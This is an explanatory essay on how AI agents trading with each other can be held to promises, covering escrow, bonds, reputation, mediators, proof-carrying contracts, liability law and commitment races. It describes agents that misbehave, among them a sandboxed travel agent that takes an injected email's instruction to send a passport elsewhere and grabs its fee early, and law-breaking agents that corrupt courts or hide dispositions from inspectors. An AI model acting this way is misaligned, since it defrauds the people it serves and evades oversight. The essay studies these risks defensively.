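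|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers | 40, 20 | −20, −160 |
| Seller doesn't deliver | −60, 60 | −120, −120 |

With the deposits, a buyer that has received the data does better to confirm, but so does a buyer that has received nothing, because confirming recovers 60 of its deposit. A seller that expects this can skip the work and earn 60. The deposits therefore deter the seller only if the buyer would give up 60 to punish the seller. The paper proves that the program works correctly when both sides follow the rules, but not whether they have reason to follow them.

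Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, combined two-sided deposits with cryptography for digital goods and proved that honest trade is then subgame perfect. A digital file makes this easier because software can compare it with a hash that the two sides agreed on earlier, although a matching hash doesn't show that the labels are right.

The buyer and seller could instead appoint an evaluator to test the dataset against the buyer's 500 labelled rows, but they would then have to trust the evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, lists four ways a seller can corrupt one: bribe it, run many evaluators in the hope that one is chosen, secretly own the one chosen, or substitute its own just before the appointment. A seller that sends worthless data and pays a bribe of b earns 60 − b, so it gains from any bribe below 40. The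 evaluator should therefore expect to lose more than 40 by taking a bribe.

Escrow also charges fees and depends on other software. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an agent marketplace where every job settles through the same escrow program, so a fault in that program could affect every job. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) modelled four payment protocols, including x402 and Google's AP2, and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. It notes that no single participant can enforce all the guarantees, since authorisation, payment and delivery involve different parties.

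The third party should also pay promptly. Even a one-period delay between the work and the payment would stop the present-biased seller with β = 0.6 from starting the job.

### Bonds

With a bond, the seller receives the 60 in advance but puts up a deposit B, which it loses if someone proves a breach. If that happens with probability d, cheating doesn't pay when

d × B ≥ 40.

A bond of 50 is just enough if the buyer can prove 80% of breaches. If it can prove only half, the bond has to be 80.

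The probability of detection depends on the breach. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, gives the probability of detecting timing manipulation as about zero under the weakest level of checking, 0.67 with a timeout, and at least 0.90 under the strictest level. To offset a temptation of 40, the seller would need a bond of about 60 with the timeout and 45 under the strictest checks, while no bond would be large enough under the weakest.

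Mistaken penalties matter too. If an honest seller loses its bond with probability f, the condition becomes

(d − f) × B ≥ 40.

With d at 0.8 and f at 0.05, the bond has to be about 53, and an honest seller expects to lose 2.7 of its profit of 20. With f at 0.3, the bond has to be 80, and an honest seller would refuse the deal because it would expect to lose 24.

If the buyer receives the forfeited bond, it needs less confidence in the seller. With a bond of 50 and 80% detection, a cheated buyer recovers 40 on average and loses only 20, which lowers its reliance threshold from 0.6 to 1/3. But the buyer could earn 50 from a false accusation, so it shouldn't be the one to decide whether the seller cheated.

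A seller may use one bond to support many promises. If a bond of 50 backs ten identical orders, cheating all ten buyers gains the seller 400 and costs it at most 50. Software agents may also fail together because many run on the same model. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) simulated operators that pay for damage out of bonds, with a cap on each claim. A bond of half the cap left 6,260 units of harm unpaid. A bond equal to the cap reduced this to 4,760, and larger bonds made no difference because the cap limited each payout. A bond of ten times the cap could cover only about ten claims at once. The buyer should ask how many other promises the seller's bond supports.

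*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that a larger bond makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest business more expensive, which can reduce the effort that sellers put in. If tying up money for a week costs the seller 5%, a bond of 400 costs it 20, which is its whole profit.

A bond also has to match the temptation on the due date, which may be much larger than expected. If a rival offers the seller 300 to withhold the dataset, the temptation rises to 340, and the bond of 50 is too small to deter a breach. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that penalties work poorly when a few outcomes have extreme payoffs, and they cite a $20 million loss on a blockchain from this kind of imbalance.

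### Repetition and stages

Suppose the buyer orders a new dataset every month and stops for good after the first breach. Let the continuation factor c be the probability of another order multiplied by the weight the seller gives to next month's money. An honest seller expects to earn

20 + 20c + 20c² + … = 20 / (1 − c),

while a seller that cheats earns 60 once. Honesty pays at least as well if c is 2/3 or more. A seller that values next month's money at 95% of today's and sees a 70% chance of another order has a c of 0.665, which is just too low.

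At a price of P, the condition becomes c ≥ 40/P, so paying more makes the seller more reliable. Writing about product quality in 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler similarly argued that a price above cost gives a seller future profits to lose. But the buyer's reliance threshold also rises with the price. At a price of 80, the seller needs a c of only 1/2, while the buyer has to be 80% sure of delivery.

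If both sides know the twelfth order is the last, the seller has no reason to deliver it. By backward induction, the seller then has no reason to deliver any of the earlier orders either. The buyer should avoid announcing a last order, or use escrow for it.

The buyer and seller can also split a single job into a series of small trades. The buyer could pay 12 for each of five batches of 2,000 rows, where each batch is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 8. The buyer then never has more than 12 at risk, and the seller saves only 8 by cheating on a batch, compared with 40 on the whole job. By backward induction, a purely self-interested seller would still cheat on the fifth batch, so the trade would never begin. But a much smaller incentive can now prevent that. With 80% detection, a bond of 10 is enough, compared with 50 for the whole job. A seller willing to give up 10 to keep its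 word needs no bond.

Stages work badly if the dataset is useless until it is complete. A buyer that has paid 48 for four batches might have to pay up to 100 for the last one. It should ask for the most useful rows first and fix the price of every batch at the start.

### Reputation

If each buyer orders only once, later buyers can still punish a breach by refusing to deal with the seller. The condition is again c ≥ 2/3, as long as every later buyer hears of the breach and the seller can't escape its record.

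In Gatta and colleagues' model, a long, good record brings a seller more business. The seller can invest in quality to preserve that record, or cheat by taking some of the money entrusted to it and restarting from a worse position. Reputation keeps the seller honest only if it would lose at least as much by cheating as it could take. Its losses include future business, any penalty and the cost of starting again. A better reputation increases both the possible loss and the amount the seller could take, because customers entrust more money to a seller they trust.

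Suppose c is 0.9, so that an honest name is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200. A seller that cheats and starts again at once under a free new name gets 60 now and a future worth 0.9 × 200 = 180, or 240 in total. Honesty pays only if a new name costs at least 40 or buyers make newcomers wait. With a wait of three months before the first order, cheating is worth

60 + 0.9⁴ × 200 ≈ 191,

which is just below 200. With two months, it is worth about 206. Honest newcomers must also sit through the wait, a cost that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in 2001 in their work on cheap pseudonyms.

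### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that publishes the rule it will follow, after which agents may let it decide for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its rule could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Players earn 2 each if both delegate, while a player who stays out when the other delegates earns at most 1. This resembles the programs that cooperate only with an exact copy, but the players don't have to show each other their code. In the dataset trade, the mediator would need control of both the payment and the file to exchange them together.

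The mediator may have interests of its own. Sun and colleagues give examples from blockchains, where the operators who order transactions can see other people's trades and profit by inserting their own just before or after them. An auctioneer can similarly add a fake bid after receiving the real ones. A mediator can also take a bribe to report something false, with little risk if no single participant can prove it. Even an honest mediator can produce a bad result if an agent gives it false information.

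### What language models do under these rules

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the payoffs above.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a price from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the lower bidder also takes 2 from the other. Both earn 5 if both say 5, but each gains by undercutting the other.
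- **Trust Game.** One player chooses whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both do, and 4 each if neither does. An investor whose partner doesn't share gets 0, and the partner gets 20.
- **Public Goods.** Each of three players can give up 1 to bring every player 0.5.

The Trust Game is closest to the dataset trade, although its players choose at the same time. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for a total of over 50,000 decisions.

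Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw their new partner's history. One version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, each model proposed a mediator, the group voted, and each model chose whether to delegate to the winner. Contracts worked similarly, but the models proposed payments to one another based on what each of them did.

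In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows a simulation in which models that scored well became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
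| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. In the mixed group, contracts and mediation helped most. Once the more successful models had spread, repetition did almost as well as contracts and mediation, but cooperation was much weaker when partners changed every round.

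Game theory doesn't predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation between rational players, though repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the better one. Under reputation, the models mostly didn't. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. If AI buyers behave the same way, a seller gains little from a good record.

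Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. The researchers think Claude was sometimes too generous. The models had trouble writing contracts for the Trust Game, where Claude's proposals made cooperation a rational choice 83% of the time and the other models' proposals only 50% to 67%. If a buyer's agent drafts its own contract, someone should check the incentives and the division of the gains.

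The experiment assumed that the contracts and mediators were enforceable. The researchers' software made every agreed payment, and every mediator followed its published rule. The scores of 0.70 and 0.80 therefore measure how well models use a guarantee that someone else provides. The buyer of the dataset still needs a way to provide that guarantee.

### Contracts that require a proof before each action

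*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that blocks forbidden actions without having to predict what an agent wants. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which controls all its tools. With every action it requests, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is invalid. This check is easy even when the proof was hard for the agent to find.

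Let C(s) mean that the situation s satisfies the contract. The agent has to prove that

for every s that fits what it can see and satisfies C, and every s′ that the action could lead to, C(s′) holds.

The agent must also prove that the Airlock's model of the tool covers the action. For example, an agent that has committed 900 euros of a 2,000-euro budget can prove that a booking of up to 1,100 euros, including fees, is within the limit.

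In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an AI model and prompt that both sides fix in advance. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, and the agent then misbehaves.

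1. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses.
2. It asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again, but the Airlock returns the recorded answer.
3. It finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books it.
4. An email tells it to send the passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock refuses, without having to recognise the email as an attack.
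5. It claims the fee before the consulate grants the visa, and the Airlock refuses again. Once the visa arrives and all three nights have bookings, the agent can prove that the job is complete. The Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking the family.

The Airlock returns the fee to the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, so neither side can use the escrow to cheat the other.

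Ciliberto and colleagues prove that these guarantees hold even for a hostile agent, under seven assumptions.

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The models of the tools cover everything that can happen while a tool runs.
3. The contract starts in a situation that satisfies its terms, and the Airlock's own actions preserve them.
4. The Airlock runs as designed.
5. Its records match the world.
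6. The terms are enough to protect what the parties want to protect.
7. The agent can act only through the Airlock.

The fourth and seventh assumptions depend partly on attestation, which a seller with access to the machine may be able to forge. The fifth fails if a hotel charges a fee that the records don't cover, because the agent can then exceed the budget without the records showing it.

The sixth assumption is often the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a contract asks for a hotel and a flight but never says that both must be for the same city and the same nights. An agent could then fulfil every term and still arrange a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to win a high rating from the AI model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to look for such gaps before anyone signs. *RAILS* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent with valid authority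 deals with an honest merchant but orders the wrong thing.

The system also can't make an agent do the work. An agent that stops after the first booking stays within the limits on its actions. The family gets its fee back but has no trip. Proof-carrying contracts can therefore make some breaches impossible, but they only make non-delivery unprofitable.

In the dataset trade, the Airlock could hold the buyer's payment of 60 and the buyer's 500 test rows. Once the seller's agent proved that its file had 10,000 rows and met the accuracy target, the Airlock would release the file to the buyer and the payment to the seller. The seller would choose between 20 and 0, and the buyer could not refuse to pay. The test would be reliable only if the seller didn't know which rows it used.

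Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and checked their proofs in Lean. They have not yet measured how often people can write adequate contracts or whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough. Their paper covers one agent under one contract and suggests deposits or insurance for cases where an assumption fails.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically when set conditions hold. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that such programs suit AI agents because nobody can sue an agent, and the program can serve as agreement, escrow and court. This works well if a computer can check the condition, for example by verifying a cryptographic proof that a calculation is complete.

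A program on a blockchain has no direct information about events outside the blockchain. If payment depends on whether a parcel arrived or a hotel suits a family, someone has to report it, and a false report can make the program pay the wrong party. Sun and colleagues argue that AI agents may find it easier to supply such false inputs than to attack the program itself.

The Airlock also controls actions outside a blockchain, such as emails and bookings, and it can make payments through one. It still depends on the services that supply its records. In the dataset trade, either system could test the file automatically, but a smart contract on a public blockchain would also have to keep the buyer's test rows secret.

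### Who is liable for a breach

The law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person who can owe damages. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), accountability usually falls on the company that uses the agent and on that company's staff. The firm also notes that a new California law prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm.

In the United States, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 already covers contracts made by an "electronic agent". Baker McKenzie explains that the definition seems broad enough to include modern AI agents. A court can't reject a contract solely because such an agent helped form it, but the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind.

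The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes two doctrines that could help the buyer establish that link. Under apparent authority, a company may be bound if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could act for it. Under ratification, a company that knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal may be treated as having approved it. A seller's principal that knew about the deal and kept the 60 would therefore find it hard to deny the sale.

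Courts have disagreed about what chatbots say, partly because the cases differed.

- In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held it liable, as Language Log's *Legally binding hallucinations* (2024) recounts.
- A German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's false statements. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), it rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.
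- In China, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. It then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, as Sixth Tone reports. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that he was owed nothing. City News Service quotes the court as finding that AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". Neither side appealed, and Gowling WLG, another law firm, says that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

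Air Canada and the medical practice had put chatbots on their websites to speak to customers about their services. The Chinese chatbot was answering a general question, and its developer had never offered to insure the answers. The seller's agent is more like Air Canada's, because its principal deployed it to sell data. But its promise may have little legal force in a country that follows the Hangzhou court's reasoning, so the buyer should get the principal's own signature.

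The principal may also try to recover its losses from the company that supplied the agent. But Clifford Chance (2026) warns that many technology contracts leave the customer, in this case the principal, responsible for an agent it can't fully control. The buyer should therefore check that the principal itself has enough money to pay a claim.

The threat of a lawsuit works like a bond if the buyer would carry it out. Suppose a court would award 100, the value of the missing data. The seller has reason to deliver if it sees at least a 40% chance of having to pay. But if suing would cost the buyer 120, the buyer wouldn't sue, and the threat wouldn't deter the seller. For a trade this small, escrow is probably more useful than the right to sue.

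### Agents that would break the law

Legal enforcement also requires a court that can find the promiser's assets and reach an honest decision. AI agents willing to break the law could undermine both, which would weaken agreements made today about what companies or governments will do once they have much more capable AI.

Suppose two companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They would like to sign an agreement to share the profits and follow minimum safety rules, so that neither has to rush. The first company worries that the second will one day have an agent whose goal is to raise the value of the second company's shares. That agent might secretly earn money elsewhere and send it straight to the shareholders, where the first company could never claim it. It might also corrupt the courts. If the first company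 expects this, it has little reason to sign, even if the second company's current managers are sincere.

In the dataset trade, such an agent would lower the probability that a breach leads to a penalty. If that probability falls from 40% to 10%, the penalty needed to offset a temptation of 40 rises from 100 to 400.

Under one proposed solution, both companies would promise that their advanced agents will obey the law and treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check the agents and how the companies trained them. Neither company could use AI in a dispute with the other unless both had equal access to it, and any unclear term would be read in the way that restricts the agents more.

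Even supporters accept that such an agreement could fail, because an inspector may miss a hidden disposition or a company may change the agent after the inspection. Critics have also asked which country's law an agent should follow when it operates in several, and what it should do when it expects a court to overturn a bad precedent. Breaking the law is sometimes morally justified, so an agent that always obeyed could do harm under an unjust government. Supporters reply that developers can start by teaching AI systems to interpret and apply whichever legal system people choose, and leave the choice of law to governments. That would help the two companies only if they could agree on the law and verify that each other's agents followed it.

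## Decide what should not be bound

A bond, an escrow or a published program can hold an agent to its promise to deliver, but it can also hold an agent to a threat or to a demand it would otherwise have dropped. Even a promise both sides wanted can do harm if circumstances change and neither side can undo it.

### Demands that nobody can withdraw

Suppose agents A and B have 100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. If neither binds itself beforehand, they split it equally. But before the talks, each can bind itself to demanding 70, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. An agent that hasn't bound itself will accept 30, because 30 is better than nothing. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

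| | B commits to 70 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 70 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| A stays flexible | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

If A expects B to stay flexible, A gains by committing. If A expects B to commit, A does better to stay flexible. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with a probability q that leaves the other indifferent:

70(1 − q) = 30q + 50(1 − q), so q = 0.4.

Each agent commits 40% of the time, so both commit and talks collapse 16% of the time. Each expects 70 × 0.6 = 42, although each would get 50 if neither could commit. Larger demands make this worse. If the agents could commit to a demand of 90, each would do so 80% of the time, talks would collapse 64% of the time, and each would expect only 18.

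The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one side always commits and the other always yields. An agent that can commit first, and prove it before the other decides, gets 70 with no risk of collapse. The danger comes from commitments that the other side discovers too late. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either sees the other's commitment.

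One remedy is a commitment that lapses if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one, but this gives the rival a reason to make a firm demand and collect the 70. As DiGiovanni points out, each agent may therefore prefer to make its own demand unconditional.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI systems might compete to bind themselves before they have thought enough. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation arose. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

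1. An agent of this kind gives way to any commitment it knows about when it decides.
2. Whoever commits first therefore gets better terms from those who decide later.
3. Each agent has reason to commit before it learns about the others. "First" refers to what an agent has learned, more than to the time on a clock, so an agent can lose the race by studying its rival for too long.
4. Agents that commit in ignorance of one another may choose commitments that clash.

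Adopting updateless decision theory would amount to making many such commitments at once.

The clash can happen even if neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but measure it by different standards of fairness, and go to war when they meet years later. Suppose A can use all of the 100 but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117.

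Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might be more exposed to this than people are. A change to its code can give a program a lifelong resolve to take revenge, which people can rarely form. Other agents may find that resolve easier to believe if they can read the code. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and some may care little about their reputation because they don't expect to meet many powerful rivals.

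Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may not foresee the disaster and choose a wiser commitment, because it has to commit early to gain the advantage, possibly before it is wise enough. Critics may object that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to do much damage. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

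Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a more constructive reply, in which an agent refuses unfair offers only some of the time. If A accepts 30 with probability 0.7, a rival that demands 70 expects 49, so it gains nothing over the 50 from an equal split. Two agents that honestly disagree about fairness still reach a deal 70% of the time. This helps only if the rival learns of the policy before it locks in its demand.

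Kokotajlo said he held his claims weakly and was not certain that the problem is big. The argument is strongest for agents that meet rarely, have a lot at stake and cannot quickly verify each other's commitments. It applies much less to a buyer and a seller who trade every month.

### Making a clash less costly

Another approach is to reduce the damage when demands clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone.

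In their example, two countries each appoint a delegate to decide whether to claim an oil-rich desert. Each delegate also raises an army, because an army can invade an undefended neighbour. If both claim the desert, they fight. The countries can't predict what their delegates will do, so they can't tell whether a fixed division of the desert would be an improvement. But they can both tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and to treat claims by both sides as if they still meant war. These are the countries' true payoffs.

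| Who claims the desert | With armies | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same claims. The only change is that a double claim has a better result.

The instructions must be public and binding, and each must take effect only if the other country gives a matching one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and gain 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other delegate does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and payoff scale.

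The delegates must also keep bargaining as if a clash would still leave both sides with nothing. In the bargain over 100, suppose the two sides arrange to get 20 each, instead of nothing, if both have committed to 70. If each still commits with probability 0.4, each side's expected payoff rises from 42 to 42 + 0.16 × 20 = 45.2. But if they take the 20 into account, each commits with probability 2/3 in the new equilibrium. Talks then fail 44% of the time, and each side expects only 36.7, which is less than the original 42.

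DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions that stop agents from raising their demands. One requires an agent to demand the same as it would if its counterpart had refused to take part. A stricter one requires it to demand the same as it would if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse. An agent that demands 60 whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected a refusal, meets only the first. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

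An early version of the idea protects one side against threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. A principal gives its agent a surrogate goal, something extra to care about that the principal doesn't share. If the agent concedes to threats against this goal as readily as to threats against the principal's own goals, and the threatener would lose slightly less by carrying them out, the threatener will target the surrogate goal instead. Carrying out the threat then doesn't harm what the principal cares about.

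Both versions require an agent to prove that it is acting on altered preferences, which is hard if nobody can see how it decides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, avoid this with promises that others can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a slip of paper, and they turn the slips over together. They then run the lottery over real actions that they agreed in advance for that pair of slips. Each original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so if both write "navy", each loses 4 instead of 10. (The paper's table gives a loss of 5.5, which doesn't fit its formula.) Neither country has to inspect the other's reasoning, because both can see whether the agreed lottery took place.

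Such a lottery can't help in the bargain over 100. Every successful split already uses the whole 100, so those payoffs can't rise for both sides, and a rescaling that leaves them unchanged also leaves the payoffs from a collapse at 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around this by adding an outside bettor. In this bargain, their scheme works as follows.

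1. The two sides agree to write down their demands instead of locking them in.
2. If both write 70, they close the deal anyway but give the whole 100 to the bettor. Each still gets nothing from the bargain, so neither has a new reason to write 70.
3. A bettor who expects this to happen 16% of the time will pay up to 16 in advance for the right to that money.
4. Each side keeps 8 of the 16 whatever happens, which raises its expected payoff from 42 to 50.

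The two sides must make no other commitments before the sale, the bettor must have no influence over their choices, and they must not learn the price until afterwards.

An agent may reject an improvement that would benefit everyone if it fears that agreeing will weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that keep their original demands but switch to a better outcome if those demands clash and both programs name the same alternative. For example, two scheduling assistants that each insist on a different time could both fall back on a third slot instead of cancelling the meeting. The paper proves that an agent never expects to do worse by using such a program, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

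The paper also shows that, under similar assumptions, agents will accept a fallback that gives each the least it could get from any efficient deal. If the only possible splits are 70–30, 50–50 and 30–70, the fallback gives each agent 30. DiGiovanni has since warned that one of the paper's programs offers the fallback unconditionally, which encourages exploitation. With 30 guaranteed, an agent can never do worse by demanding 70 than by yielding, so both would demand 70 every time and end up with 30 each.

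Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and then they face the same bargaining problem over that choice. An agent that has already made an irrevocable demand may be unable to adopt any improvement. A principal therefore has good reason to stop its agent from making irrevocable demands until the agent has looked for such improvements.

### Whether stronger commitments would help

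The effect of better commitment devices depends largely on whether they make promises or threats easier to believe. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a future with several powerful AI systems and classifies the ways they might make their commitments credible.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each system examines how the other decides | Complex systems may stay opaque, and one may rig its surroundings before the inspection |
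| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system checks everyone's intentions | Running it may cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Network of trust | A and C don't trust each other, but both trust B, which vouches for them | It depends on which systems happen to trust each other |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism responds to set conditions | It is inflexible and can misfire |
| Delegation | A principal sends an agent with different incentives | Others still have to verify those incentives |
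| Repeated dealings | A system that breaks its word loses later business | It may be honest only while the stakes are low |

Leskelä finds potentially serious drawbacks in every approach and expects some pairs of systems to trust each other much more easily than others. She tentatively concludes that cooperative commitments will be easier to make than threats, because most ways of proving an intention need the other side's help. A trading partner has good reason to examine the proof, but the target of a threat can refuse to look at it. An illegal threat, such as a kidnapper's threat to kill a hostage, also can't be backed by an enforceable contract.

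Simple automatic devices are the exception. They suit threats because their target can easily understand them, but they are too crude for most trade agreements. They can also go off by mistake. Leskelä points to nuclear deterrence, where unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to near-launches.

Leskelä is less confident than Kokotajlo that AI systems will easily make their commitments credible. A change to an agent's code may bind the agent without convincing anyone else that it is bound. In the bargain over 100, an agent that can both bind itself and prove it gets 70. If both agents can bind themselves but neither can prove it in time, each expects only 42. So a device that binds an agent faster than others can verify it may be worse than no device.

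*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) treats both a lack and an excess of commitment as risks. It notes that the inability to commit credibly to peace is widely recognised as a major cause of costly conflict, but it also lists threats, extortion, rigidity and mistaken commitments among the dangers. The research it suggests includes institutions and mutual transparency to make agreements more reliable, as well as limits on commitment power and a continuing role for humans. An agent could use the same kind of commitment for attack or defence, since a policy of never negotiating with terrorists is also a commitment.

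Greater transparency has a similar double effect. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that it lets agents verify cooperative commitments but may also make aggressive ones more credible. Together, these sources suggest that principals should make it easy to bind an agent to a trade that both sides have accepted, and hard to bind it to a threat or a demand.

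An agreement can also benefit everyone who signs it at the expense of everyone else. Hammond and colleagues say collusion generally means secretive cooperation at the expense of others. Sellers that agree to keep prices high are often tempted to undercut one another, which protects their customers. If the sellers could make fully reliable promises, customers would lose this protection. Anyone who runs a marketplace or oversees AI agents should therefore consider who would be harmed by a commitment before helping to enforce it.

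### When circumstances change

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation. Almost every real contract is incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything and couldn't check every condition even if they did. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 economics Nobel Prize for work on contracts, studied who should have the right to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover.

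If the seller has that right without limits, its promise is worth little. Suppose the buyer has paid 60 and the work will still cost the seller 40. The seller claims its costs have risen and asks for another 50. The dataset is worth 100 to the buyer, who can't recover the 60, so the buyer pays and loses 10 overall. A buyer that foresees this won't pay the first 60. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

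A promise that nobody can revise has the opposite fault. If the cost of the work really jumps from 40 to 150, the seller spends 150 to deliver something worth 100. The seller loses 90 and the buyer gains 40, so together they are 50 worse off than if they had made no deal.

Letting the buyer release the seller would avoid that waste. The buyer would accept any payment above 100 in place of the data, and the seller would pay anything below 150 to escape the work. If they settle halfway, at 125, the buyer ends up with 65 and the seller with −65. But the buyer then profits from the seller's bad luck, and a long dispute over the amount could use up much of what they save. It is usually better to agree on the exit terms in advance.

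Whether to make a fixed commitment, a commitment with listed exceptions, or no commitment depends on what could change, who can check that change, and who would bear the harm.

| Form | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | It takes effect quickly, its worst result is small and known, and any discretion would let one side take advantage of the other | Releasing the payment once the file has passed the agreed test |
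| Listed exceptions | Costs or needs may change before the due date, and the promiser can't gain by claiming an exception falsely | Producing the dataset within seven days |
| None | It would threaten someone or make a demand on them, or the parties will know much more before they have to decide | Fixing today how to divide the profits from an unknown future product |

In the dataset trade, the seller's promise to produce the data belongs in the second row. These are the results of four possible terms if the cost jumps to 150 after the buyer has paid.

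| Terms | Buyer | Seller | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller must deliver whatever happens | 40 | −90 | −50 |
| The seller may refund the 60 instead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The seller may pay the buyer 100 instead | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| Nothing binds the seller, and it keeps the 60 | −60 | 60 | 0 |

The last three terms all avoid the waste, but they lead to different choices when the work costs a different amount. A seller that can cancel by refunding 60 will do so whenever the work costs more than 60. At a cost of 80, it would cancel a job that was still worth 20 to the two sides together. A seller that must pay 100 will cancel only if the work costs more than 100, which is exactly when delivery would destroy value. The buyer doesn't need to check the seller's costs, because the seller has no reason to pay 100 to avoid 40 of work. Lawyers use the term expectation damages for a payment that leaves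 the other side as well off as performance would have.

This exception also makes the seller more willing to trade. If the cost has a 10% chance of jumping to 150, a seller with a fixed commitment expects to earn 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 90 = 9. With the option to pay 100, it expects 14. The seller would accept a fixed commitment only if the chance of a jump were no more than about 18%, but with the exception it would accept a chance of up to one third.

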